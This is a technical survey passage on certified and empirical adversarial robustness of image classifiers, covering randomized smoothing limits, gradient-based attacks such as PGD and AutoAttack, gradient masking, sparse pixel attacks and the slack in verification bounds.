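| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
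|---|---|
| 200 | $1.83\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ |

The number of noisy copies sampled caps the certified radius, even for a base classifier that returns the same class for every input, so that no attack can change its output. Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times as much computation and raises the cap by only $0.54\sigma$. Published certified accuracies drop abruptly to zero at some radius because of this cap. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100,000 copies, for example, no input can have a certified radius above 0.95.

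### Where the slack comes from

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows how much each approximation reduces the certified radius. The network returns class A wherever $h_1 + h_2 < 2.5$. With noise of $\sigma = 1$ around the origin, A gets 86.7% of the votes. The table compares the smoothed classifier's true $\ell_2$ limit with the radii that can be certified, assuming the sampled votes split in exactly the expected proportion.

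| Basis | $\ell_2$ radius |
|---|---|
| True limit of the smoothed classifier | 1.16 |
| Exact vote share | 1.11 |
| 100,000 votes | 1.10 |
| 1,000 votes | 0.95 |

The gap between 1.16 and 1.11 arises because the certificate uses only the vote share. It must therefore hold even if A's region is a half-space, whereas the actual region is a half-space with two corners cut off. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* points out that any two functions with the same smoothed value at an input get the same bound there, whatever their shapes. The bound is exact for a linear base classifier, but for a neural network the size of the gap depends on how far A's region is from a half-space.

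With more than two classes, the sampling procedure further reduces the certified radius by replacing $p_B$ with $1 - p_A$. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 0.5$, this lowers the radius from 0.73 to 0.64. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the formula with both shares can certify decisions even when $p_A$ is below one half. For instance, shares of 0.4 and 0.2 give a radius of $0.29\sigma$, while the procedure that uses $1 - p_A$ abstains.

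The third loss appears when the budget is not an $\ell_2$ distance. As with the Lipschitz certificate, the disc has to cover the whole square, so the radius of 1.11 certifies changes of only 0.79 per coordinate, although the smoothed classifier is stable up to about 0.99.

### Limits in high dimensions

For an input with $d$ coordinates, an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ certifies an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 224×224 pixels. On ImageNet, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 therefore certifies an $\ell_\infty$ radius of less than one brightness step.

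Changing the kind of noise does not necessarily avoid this loss. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved upper limits, for several kinds of noise, on the largest $\ell_p$ radius that holds for every base classifier with the same top two vote shares. These limits matter mainly for $p > 2$, which includes $\ell_\infty$.

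| Noise | Condition on the shares | Upper limit on the $\ell_p$ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and identical in each coordinate, symmetric, variance $\sigma^2$, continuous support | $p_A \ge 1/2$ | $\dfrac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,d^{1/2-1/p}}\left(\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$ |
| Generalized Gaussian (includes Gaussian and Laplace) | $e^{-d/4} < p_B \le p_A < 1 - e^{-d/4}$ | $\dfrac{2\sigma}{d^{1/2-1/p}}\left(\sqrt{\ln\dfrac{1}{1-p_A}} + \sqrt{\ln\dfrac{1}{p_B}}\right)$ |
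| Uniform between $-b$ and $b$ in each coordinate | none | $2b/d^{1-1/p}$ |
| Uniform in an $\ell_1$ ball of radius $b$ | none | $2b/d$ |

The proof of the first limit uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all coordinates. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but an attacker who raises every coordinate by $\epsilon$ raises the sum by $\epsilon d$, which grows faster with $d$. For $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the first limit is about three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies, so switching to other noise of this type could increase the certified radius by at most that factor.

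Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved a related result for arbitrary noise distributions, including ones where the coordinates depend on each other. Suppose the noise guarantees an $\ell_p$ radius of $\epsilon$, with $p > 2$, for every base classifier and every input where the top two shares differ by more than $\Delta$. Then in at least 99% of the coordinates, the average squared noise must be at least of the order of

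$$\epsilon^2\, d^{\,1-2/p}\,\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}.$$

For $\ell_\infty$, the required noise variance grows in proportion to $d$. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing the radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is close to the best that smoothing can do. To certify a change of 8 brightness steps per value on ImageNet, the $\ell_2$ radius would have to be 12.2. With 100,000 copies, the cap means that $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full brightness range. Noise that strong would leave hardly anything of the image.

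These theorems apply to guarantees that hold for all base classifiers, so they don't cover certificates that use more information about the particular one. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one such approach, double sampling, which also collects votes under a second noise distribution. The extra votes rule out some of the worst-case base classifiers, but collecting them takes more computation.

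A higher input dimension $d$ need not shrink $\ell_2$ certificates if the noise level $\sigma$ stays fixed. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the certified radius does shrink with dimension, citing a bound for symmetric noise that contains the factor $5/\sqrt{d}$. But that factor multiplies the radius of a ball containing a given share of the noise, which for Gaussian noise grows like $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the bound stays near $5\sigma$. The practical limit is how much noise a classifier can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues argue that classifiers can tolerate more noise on higher-resolution images, since averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it.

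*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that, for narrow or bounded decision regions, the certified radius first grows with the noise level $\sigma$ and then falls to zero. When $\sigma$ is large, most noisy copies land outside the region and the class loses the vote.

### Current results and their cost

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Newer systems often put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. The denoiser's errors can cause misclassifications, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on noise chosen to make those errors as harmful as possible (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*).

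The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at three $\ell_2$ radii. The figures for the noise-trained models come from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024), and those for the unmodified denoising system come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

| Base classifier | $\sigma$ | Noisy copies | Ordinary accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
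|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 0.25 | 100,000 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on noisy images | 0.5 | 100,000 | 57.2 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 0 |
| Trained on noisy images | 1.0 | 100,000 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 19.4 |
| Denoiser and existing classifier | 0.5 | 10,000 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser and existing classifier | 1.0 | 10,000 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 24.0 |
| Denoiser and retrained classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 0.5 | 10,000 | 79 | 74 | 64 | – |
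| Denoiser and retrained classifier (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 1.0 | 10,000 | 68 | – | – | 40 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their figure of 64% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, their method reached 62.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, even the unmodified denoising system does much better than LipNeXt, the largest of the Lipschitz networks, which reached 22.4%. But LipNeXt certifies an image with a single run of the network and no sampling error.

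Smoothing takes far longer per image. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. At that rate, according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 images of the validation set takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 noisy copies took 14 seconds on a recent graphics processor. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares and uses held-out images to calibrate how far to trust its predictions.

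The table also shows that no single noise level is best at every radius. However, the derivation of the radius assumes the same $\sigma$ at the original and the altered input, so choosing $\sigma$ separately for each input can invalidate the certificate. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives an example of this with a method that picks $\sigma$ to maximize the radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids the problem by having a second smoothed classifier choose $\sigma$ from a short list, certifying that choice as well, and reporting the smaller of the two radii. It raised the time per image to 23 seconds and beat an earlier per-input method at most radii. On ImageNet, the unmodified denoising system with $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5 was still slightly better at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. But with the dual method, one model also certifies some images at 2.0, where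 that system certifies none.

### The dispute over average certified radius

Many papers summarize a smoothed model by its average certified radius (ACR) over a test set, counting misclassified inputs as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using this average because it rewards improvements on inputs that are already easy. Ignoring sampling error, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds $0.76\sigma$ to the radius, about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.78. Raising the correct class's share of noisy samples from 0.1 to 0.4 usually adds nothing.

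In their example, half of the inputs belong to each of two classes and $\sigma = 1$. One classifier always returns the same class, so its vote is unanimous and it is right on half the inputs. The other is right on every input, with 90% of the vote. With 100 copies, the second classifier has the higher average radius, 0.756 compared with 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.913 compared with 0.909, and it stays ahead for all larger numbers of copies. At 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while the other classifier's average cannot exceed 1.28.

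Trained models show a milder version of the same effect. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the CAT-RS training method raised the average radius from 0.56, the result of plain training on noisy images, to 0.76. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 68.7% to 62.3%. Sun and colleagues then designed a method that discards hard images during training and concentrates on easy ones. It matched or slightly exceeded the best average radius at every noise level they tested on CIFAR-10.

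The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it is a reasonable summary for someone who values every radius equally. Sun and colleagues accept that the training methods made real progress at large radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues still report the average as a measure of overall robustness, but they also report certified accuracy at each radius, which makes any loss on hard inputs visible. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels, or the full distribution of $p_A$. Either would expose the constant classifier, because its accuracy never rises above 50%.

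### The certificate belongs to the voting model

A smoothed classifier can give a different answer from its base classifier. In the two-neuron example, the network returns class A at the corner $(1, 1)$ with a margin of 0.5, but with $\sigma = 1$, class B wins the vote there with 50.3%. A certificate for the vote therefore doesn't apply to the base classifier.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) studies four simulated robots on an 8×8 grid, each of which sees only a 5×5 window around itself. A shared policy network controls whether each robot waits or moves in one of four directions. Without protection, 95.8% of robots reached their goals on unaltered observations, but only 2.5% did in the worst of 21 attack settings. Ahmed's best training method, which includes a term that enlarges the smoothing radius, raised worst-case success to 77.5%, with 95.0%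 success on unaltered observations.

Ahmed also calculated smoothing certificates for the policies, with $\sigma = 0.10$ and 500 noisy copies per observation. The average radius was 0.141 for the best policy and 0.088 for the unprotected one. But when the robots acted on the majority vote, success on unaltered observations dropped to about 65% for every policy. Ahmed therefore deployed the network without smoothing and used the certified radius only to compare how smooth the trained policies were. The 77.5% figure was measured against particular attacks and is not certified.

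The radius was a poor guide even for that comparison. The largest average radius, 0.207, was close to the cap of 0.22 for 500 copies, but the policy that achieved it, when deployed without smoothing, succeeded only 57.5% of the time on unaltered observations and 0.8% of the time in the worst attack setting. Even if the robots followed the vote, these certificates would not cover attacks that change each of the 75 input values by up to 0.20, because such attacks can produce an $\ell_2$ change of 1.7.

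## Attack search: rankings and the movement they find

A successful attack proves that a decision is unstable. If the attack fails, the movement it found is only a lower bound on the achievable movement $D^*$, and how close it is to $D^*$ depends on how the attack searches. Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes with each pixel value, to guide the search.

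### One step along the gradient

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It works with the loss $J$, the quantity that training minimises, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the attack computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by the full budget:

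$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x)\big).$$

This is the best possible change if the loss is linear around $x$, because the change in loss is then the sum of the pixel changes, each weighted by its derivative.

The attack is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model that applies an increasing function to a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at a budget of 0.25 the attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%, the most that any attack within that budget could cause. They also attacked a deeper network on all ten digits at the same budget and reached an error of 89.4%, but a better attack might have raised that error further. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was meant to be fast, not optimal.

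A gradient attack can fail completely even on the two-neuron network from the earlier sections. The movement there is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the original input is $(0, 0)$, and each coordinate can change by at most 1. Both ReLU inputs start at zero, where ReLU has no derivative and the usual software returns 0 by convention. The gradient is therefore zero, so the attack stays where it is and reports a movement of 0.

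From $(0.1, 0)$, both neurons are active and the movement is $2x_1$. Its gradient is $(2, 0)$, so a step of size 1 leads to $(1.1, 0)$. Clipping that to the square gives $(1, 0)$, where the movement is 2, the largest possible. If the starting margin were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the decision would be unstable, and the attack from $(0, 0)$ would still find no movement.

### Many steps from random starts

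Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x^t))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. The attack usually starts from a random point in the set and can repeat the search from several such points, keeping the best result.

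In the example network, starting points in three quarters of the square lead to a movement of 2. In the remaining quarter, where $x_1 < -|x_2|$, both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. The chance that five independent starts all fall in that quarter is about one in a thousand.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the runs ended at many different inputs, about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does.

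They also acknowledged that isolated inputs with a much higher loss could exist. A large number of restarts is weak evidence against them in high dimensions. Suppose all starts in a smaller box lead to such an input, and the box is half as wide as the perturbation set in each of the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. The box then fills $2^{-784}$ of the perturbation set, or about $10^{-236}$, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly all miss it.

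### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network has weaknesses that its gradients don't lead an attack to. In an early case, described in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), networks trained on one-step adversarial examples withstood white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients, better than black-box attacks, which don't. Adding a random step to the white-box attacks got around the masking, much as moving the start to $(0.1, 0)$ does in the example.

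Masking can also come from the scale of the logits. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla J = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}\,\nabla m,$$

where $m$ is the margin. At $(0.1, 0)$ the margin is 2.3 and the fraction is about 0.09. If we multiply all logits by 100, every decision stays the same, but the margin becomes 230 and the fraction about $10^{-100}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero, so the start that found the full movement now finds none.

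Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the same attack work much better. They therefore proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale,

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

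where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin, and any constant factor cancels.

PGD's fixed step size is another weakness. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss levelled off after a few steps, so running the attack for longer helped little. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

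The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack, which combines four searches that tend to fail in different cases. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They described it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

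Researchers also look for signs of masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists two common checks: more attack steps should lower the robust accuracy, and white-box attacks should do more damage than black-box ones. Failing either check suggests masking, but passing both doesn't rule out an undiscovered weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, found no single procedure that handles masking across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent systems.

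### A bound on one attack's path

A theorem can limit what one attack achieves without limiting other attacks. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, proved such a theorem to explain why some networks resist PGD. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a class partly at random and receives a reward if it is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under a 250-step PGD attack, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. The attack had a large budget, an $\ell_2$ distance of 7, which allows a change of about 32 brightness steps in every pixel value.

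During the attacks, the gradients of the reinforcement-trained network were smaller and often reversed direction from one step to the next, so the steps partly cancelled out. Let $x_\tau$ be the point that PGD has reached after $\tau$ steps, $R_\tau$ its distance from the original input $x_0$, and $L_m$ a Lipschitz constant of the margin on the perturbation set. Zou and colleagues proved that

$$m(x_\tau) \;\ge\; m(x_0) - L_m R_\tau.$$

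A companion bound limits how much the loss can rise along the path. It equals the sum of the gradient lengths at the points visited, multiplied by the step size, plus a term for curvature.

The bound on the margin is correct, but $R_\tau$ is only the distance this attack traveled. A Lipschitz certificate uses the whole budget instead, so it covers every allowed input. In the example network, the one-step attack from $(0, 0)$ does not move, so the path bound guarantees a margin of 2.5 only at $(0, 0)$, but the margin at $(1, 0)$ is 0.5.

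Zou and colleagues' own experiments contain the counterexamples. They attacked networks with each other's adversarial examples, all made within the same $\ell_2$ budget:

| Source of the altered images | Accuracy of the reinforcement-trained network |
|---|---|
| The network itself | 48.84% |
| The ordinarily trained network | 8.29% |

So for at least 40% of the test images, the attack on the network's own gradients failed to fool it, even though the perturbation set contained an input that did. The difference was smaller for ResNet-18, a deeper network, which had 75.44% accuracy on examples made by attacking it and 66.93% on examples made by attacking its ordinarily trained counterpart.

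AutoAttack also removed most of the apparent advantage. The lowest accuracy under its attacks was 11.96% for the reinforcement-trained six-layer network and 11.6% for the ordinary one. The transferred images lowered the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy more than AutoAttack did, although the comparison is rough because the paper doesn't say which distance AutoAttack's budget used. Zou and colleagues draw the same conclusion from these results, that the training hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them.

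Statistics of an attack's path are no more reliable. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD paths on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two had been trained on adversarial examples, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average final losses were similar on paths recorded at a budget of 0.1 (0.388 and 0.440), but their accuracies under attack at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

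Durgule concludes that loss curves don't measure robustness, but the two figures come from different budgets. At 0.1, where the paths were recorded, the accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The comparison does show that a path recorded at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one. The evidence about gradient direction is stronger because it comes from a single budget. Early in the attack, successive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other (1 means the same direction), even though the networks were about equally robust at that budget.

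### Ranking single changes

When a budget limits the number of changes, an attack has to choose which pixels or words to alter. It usually ranks the candidates by a first-order score, the fall in the margin that the gradient predicts for each change on its own. If $g_i$ is the part of the margin's gradient that belongs to pixel $i$, and $v_i$ is the proposed change to that pixel, the score is

$$s_i = -\,g_i \cdot v_i.$$

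If a grey pixel has a value of 0.2 and a gradient of $-3$, raising it to 1 is a change of 0.8, so the predicted fall in the margin is 2.4. For text, a network represents each word as a vector, and $v_i$ is the new word's vector minus the old one's. A text of 100 words and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about five million single-word replacements. One gradient calculation can score them all, while testing them individually would take about five million runs of the network.

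The sum of the $k$ highest scores can overestimate or underestimate the largest movement that $k$ changes can cause, as two tiny networks show. Each has two possible changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are either off (0) or on (1). In the AND network the movement is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and in the OR network it is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$.

| Changes | AND network | OR network |
|---|---|---|
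| Only $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 |

In the AND network, neither change has any effect alone, but together they lower the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 0.5, the decision looks stable because the scores sum to 0, but making both changes breaks it. In the OR network, either change alone lowers the margin by 1, and making both lowers it no further. If the margin starts at 1.5, the decision is stable, but the scores sum to 2, which is too large to prove it.

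Better scores would not help, because the gradient at $(0, 0)$ already predicts the effect of each change made alone exactly in both networks. The error comes entirely from the interaction between the changes, which a list of single effects does not include.

#### When a ranking becomes a certificate

The sum is exact if the effects are additive, meaning that each change lowers the margin by the same amount whatever else has changed. The worst set of up to $k$ changes is then the $k$ with the largest positive effects. Effects are additive for a linear classifier with two classes. With more classes, the calculation works for each rival class separately, and the decision is stable if the chosen class keeps its lead over all of them.

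Without additivity, a proof needs a limit on the interaction. Suppose $s_i$ is the exact effect of change $i$ on its own, and each change already made can increase the effect of a further change by at most $\beta \ge 0$. The second change then adds at most its own effect plus $\beta$, the third at most its own effect plus $2\beta$, and so on. For any set of up to $k$ changes, the movement is at most

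$$U = \big(\text{sum of the } k \text{ highest positive effects}\big) + \beta\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

The AND network has $\beta = 1$, so $U = 0 + 1 = 1$, which is exact. In the OR network, neither change strengthens the other, so $\beta = 0$ and $U = 2$, a valid bound with a slack of 1. With 20 changes there are 190 pairs, and the interaction term grows to $190\beta$, so even a weak interaction between pairs can make the bound too large to be useful.

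A bound on curvature can also give a certificate, using gradient scores instead of exact effects. If the gradient $g$ of the lead over a rival changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, a change $\delta$ lowers that lead by at most $-g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$. For $k$ pixels with three colour values each, the squared length is at most $3k$, so adding $1.5\,\lambda k$ to the sum of the $k$ highest scores gives a certified bound on the drop. No finite $\lambda$ works for a ReLU network where its gradient jumps. The two-neuron network has such a jump at $(0, 0)$, where the gradient is zero although a movement of 2 is possible.

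CROWN's backward substitution avoids this problem. It also produces a linear formula in the input, but this formula lies above the movement on the whole perturbation set instead of only touching it at one point. Ranking pixels by their largest possible contributions to the formula and adding up the top $k$ gives a valid bound if the limits for the hidden neurons hold for the same budget.

### Testing pixel rankings against the true margin

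*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well first-order scores predict real changes in the margin. The study concerns attackers who may change up to $k$ pixels to any valid colour. It starts with a Taylor bound for altering one more pixel while everything else stays fixed. Let $\Delta m$ be the true change in the margin, $C$ the number of colour channels, and $\lambda_i$ the largest rate at which the gradient for pixel $i$ can change as that pixel changes. Then

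$$\big|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v_i\big| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

To see why, suppose the attack has made a fraction $t$ of the change. The gradient has then drifted by at most $\lambda_i t\|v_i\|$ from its starting value. The resulting error adds up to at most $\lambda_i\|v_i\|^2/2$ over the whole change, and $\|v_i\|^2$ is at most $C$ because each channel moves by at most 1.

If a pixel's score exceeds $\lambda_i C/2$, changing it is certain to lower the margin. If the scores of two pixels differ by more than the sum of their error limits, their order is also certain. But the study never estimates $\lambda_i$, and ReLU networks satisfy the assumption only piecewise. The bound also covers only one additional pixel, not a set of $k$. It explains why a full change of colour can make a linear prediction wrong, but it doesn't certify any result for the networks tested.

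The study therefore measured the errors directly on the altered images that a search passes through. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the correlation between the predicted and the true change in the margin was 0.10 to 0.28, so the prediction accounts for at most about 8% of the variation. On five ImageNet models, the correlation ranged from $-0.21$ to 0.04.

The rankings were reversed on two other CIFAR-10 models, sAT and sTRADES, where pixels with higher scores tended to lower the margin less. Both models had been trained against sPGD, a gradient attack on small sets of pixels. High scores were also unreliable on some ImageNet models. For the top 0.1% of pixels on one ResNet-18, the predicted change in the margin averaged $-0.074$, but the actual change averaged $+0.020$.

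The scores failed here for a different reason than in the AND and OR networks. The study compared the true effect of swapping one altered pixel for another with the sum of the two separate effects, and found correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. The two pixels in a swap therefore interacted little, and most of the error came from using the gradient to predict the effect of changing a single pixel. Because the study only sampled swaps, this result doesn't bound the interaction among 20 pixels chosen by an attacker.

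#### Propose by gradient, accept by true loss

The study's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the ranking only to suggest changes. It begins with $k$ random pixels set to random values and repeats four steps:

1. Use the gradient to score the unaltered pixels as candidates to add and the altered ones as candidates to restore.
2. Draw pixels from both groups at random, with better-scoring ones more likely. Skip pixels that it has proposed since the last successful swap.
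3. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the signs of its gradient indicate, and restore the others to their original values.
4. Run the network and keep the swap only if the true margin has fallen.

The attack only loosely follows its ranking of pixels to add. A pixel whose score is one standard deviation above average is about 1.3 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. The factor is 2.7 for pixels to restore, whose scores were often more reliable. Following a ranking loosely limits the damage if the ranking is bad. If the scores for additions carry no information and follow a normal distribution, the study's theorem implies that proposals succeed at least 97% as often as they would if pixels were chosen uniformly at random.

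The check in the fourth step matters most. In the study's simplified model, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack on 20 pixels needs at least ten helpful ones. Without information from the gradient, a search that keeps only improvements succeeds after about 300 steps on average, while one that accepts every proposal would need about 70 million. On real CIFAR-10 models, accepting every proposal raised the share of images the attack failed to break by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. Replacing the gradient-based choice of colour with a random one raised it by at most 2.5 points.

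The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 20 pixels. Sparse-RS is a random search that uses no gradients, and the existing ensemble combines it with two versions of sPGD. All figures except the correlations are empirical robust accuracies in percent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Model | Correlation of predicted and true change | Better sPGD run | Sparse-RS | Existing ensemble | GRS | Ensemble and GRS together |
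|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal ($\ell_\infty$-trained) | 0.19 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Sehwag ($\ell_2$-trained) | 0.14 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| sAT | $-0.29$ | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| sTRADES | $-0.13$ | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

Testing sAT with sPGD alone would have overstated its robustness, because its robust accuracy was more than twice as high under sPGD as under Sparse-RS. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels once, on the original image, and never revises the order. On the nine RobustBench models, it failed to break 48% to 69% of the images, compared with 3% to 12% for GRS.

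Across the study's 18 main settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight and no more than one point weaker in nine others. The exception was the Sehwag model in the table. GRS needs less than half the ensemble's maximum computation, but it can't replace an attack like Sparse-RS where gradients are unavailable. Its success on sTRADES is partly unexplained, because it beat Sparse-RS there by 3.4 points even though none of the study's measurements of single changes favoured using the gradient on that model.

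All of these accuracies are higher than the true robust accuracy. In every row of the table, the ensemble and GRS together broke more images than either did alone, and longer searches broke still more. On sTRADES, an earlier version of GRS left 58.0% of the images unbroken after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000.

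## How far the bounds exceed the movement an attacker can achieve

When an attack fails to change a decision and a proof fails to certify it, we don't know whether the decision is robust, because the attack may be too weak or the bound too loose. In the two-neuron example, we know the movement an attacker can achieve, so we can measure how far each bound exceeds it. The table uses the original square, where each coordinate changes by at most 1 and the starting margin is 2.5.

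| Method | Bound on movement | Slack | Certifies the example for budgets below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | 2 | 0.625 |
| Backward substitution or full linear program | 3 | 1 | 0.833 |
| $\ell_2$ Lipschitz certificate | 2.83 | 0.83 | 0.884 |
| Exact | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |

All four bounds grow in proportion to the budget, because both neurons start at zero and have no constant terms. A bound that is 1.5 times too large therefore makes the certified radius 1.5 times too small. In most networks, the bounds don't grow in proportion to the budget, because a larger budget also makes more neurons unstable.

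### What makes a bound too large

Interval bounds give 4 because they add the peaks of two neurons that never peak at the same input. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) describes the same loss of precision in larger networks. Bounding the neurons of a layer one at a time in effect allows a separate worst-case input change for each neuron, while an attacker has to pick one change for all of them.

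Linear relaxations keep track of the shared inputs, and their slack of 1 comes from the triangles around the ReLUs. In deeper networks, errors also build up from layer to layer, because loose limits in one layer widen the triangles in the next. Lipschitz bounds computed by multiplying the layers' constants have a similar problem.

The Lipschitz certificate has a slack of 0.83 because it enlarges the perturbation set from a square to a disc that covers it. Methods designed for boxes have the opposite problem when the perturbation set is a ball. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the smallest box around an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions has corners $\sqrt{n}\,\rho$ from the center, which is 28 times the ball's radius for a 784-pixel image. Backward substitution uses the true ball in its last step, but it chooses the lines that bound its ReLUs as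 if every combination of neuron values in a box were possible.

#### Spending one budget several times

Certifying decisions separately also adds slack when a network makes many decisions about one input, such as a label for every pixel. Suppose decision A depends only on $x_1$ and flips when $x_1$ moves by 0.8, and decision B depends on $x_2$ in the same way. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, an attacker can flip either one, so neither can be certified on its own. Flipping both takes a change of length $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.13$, which exceeds the budget, so at least one decision always survives. Separate certificates can't show this because each is computed as if the attacker could use the whole budget on that decision.

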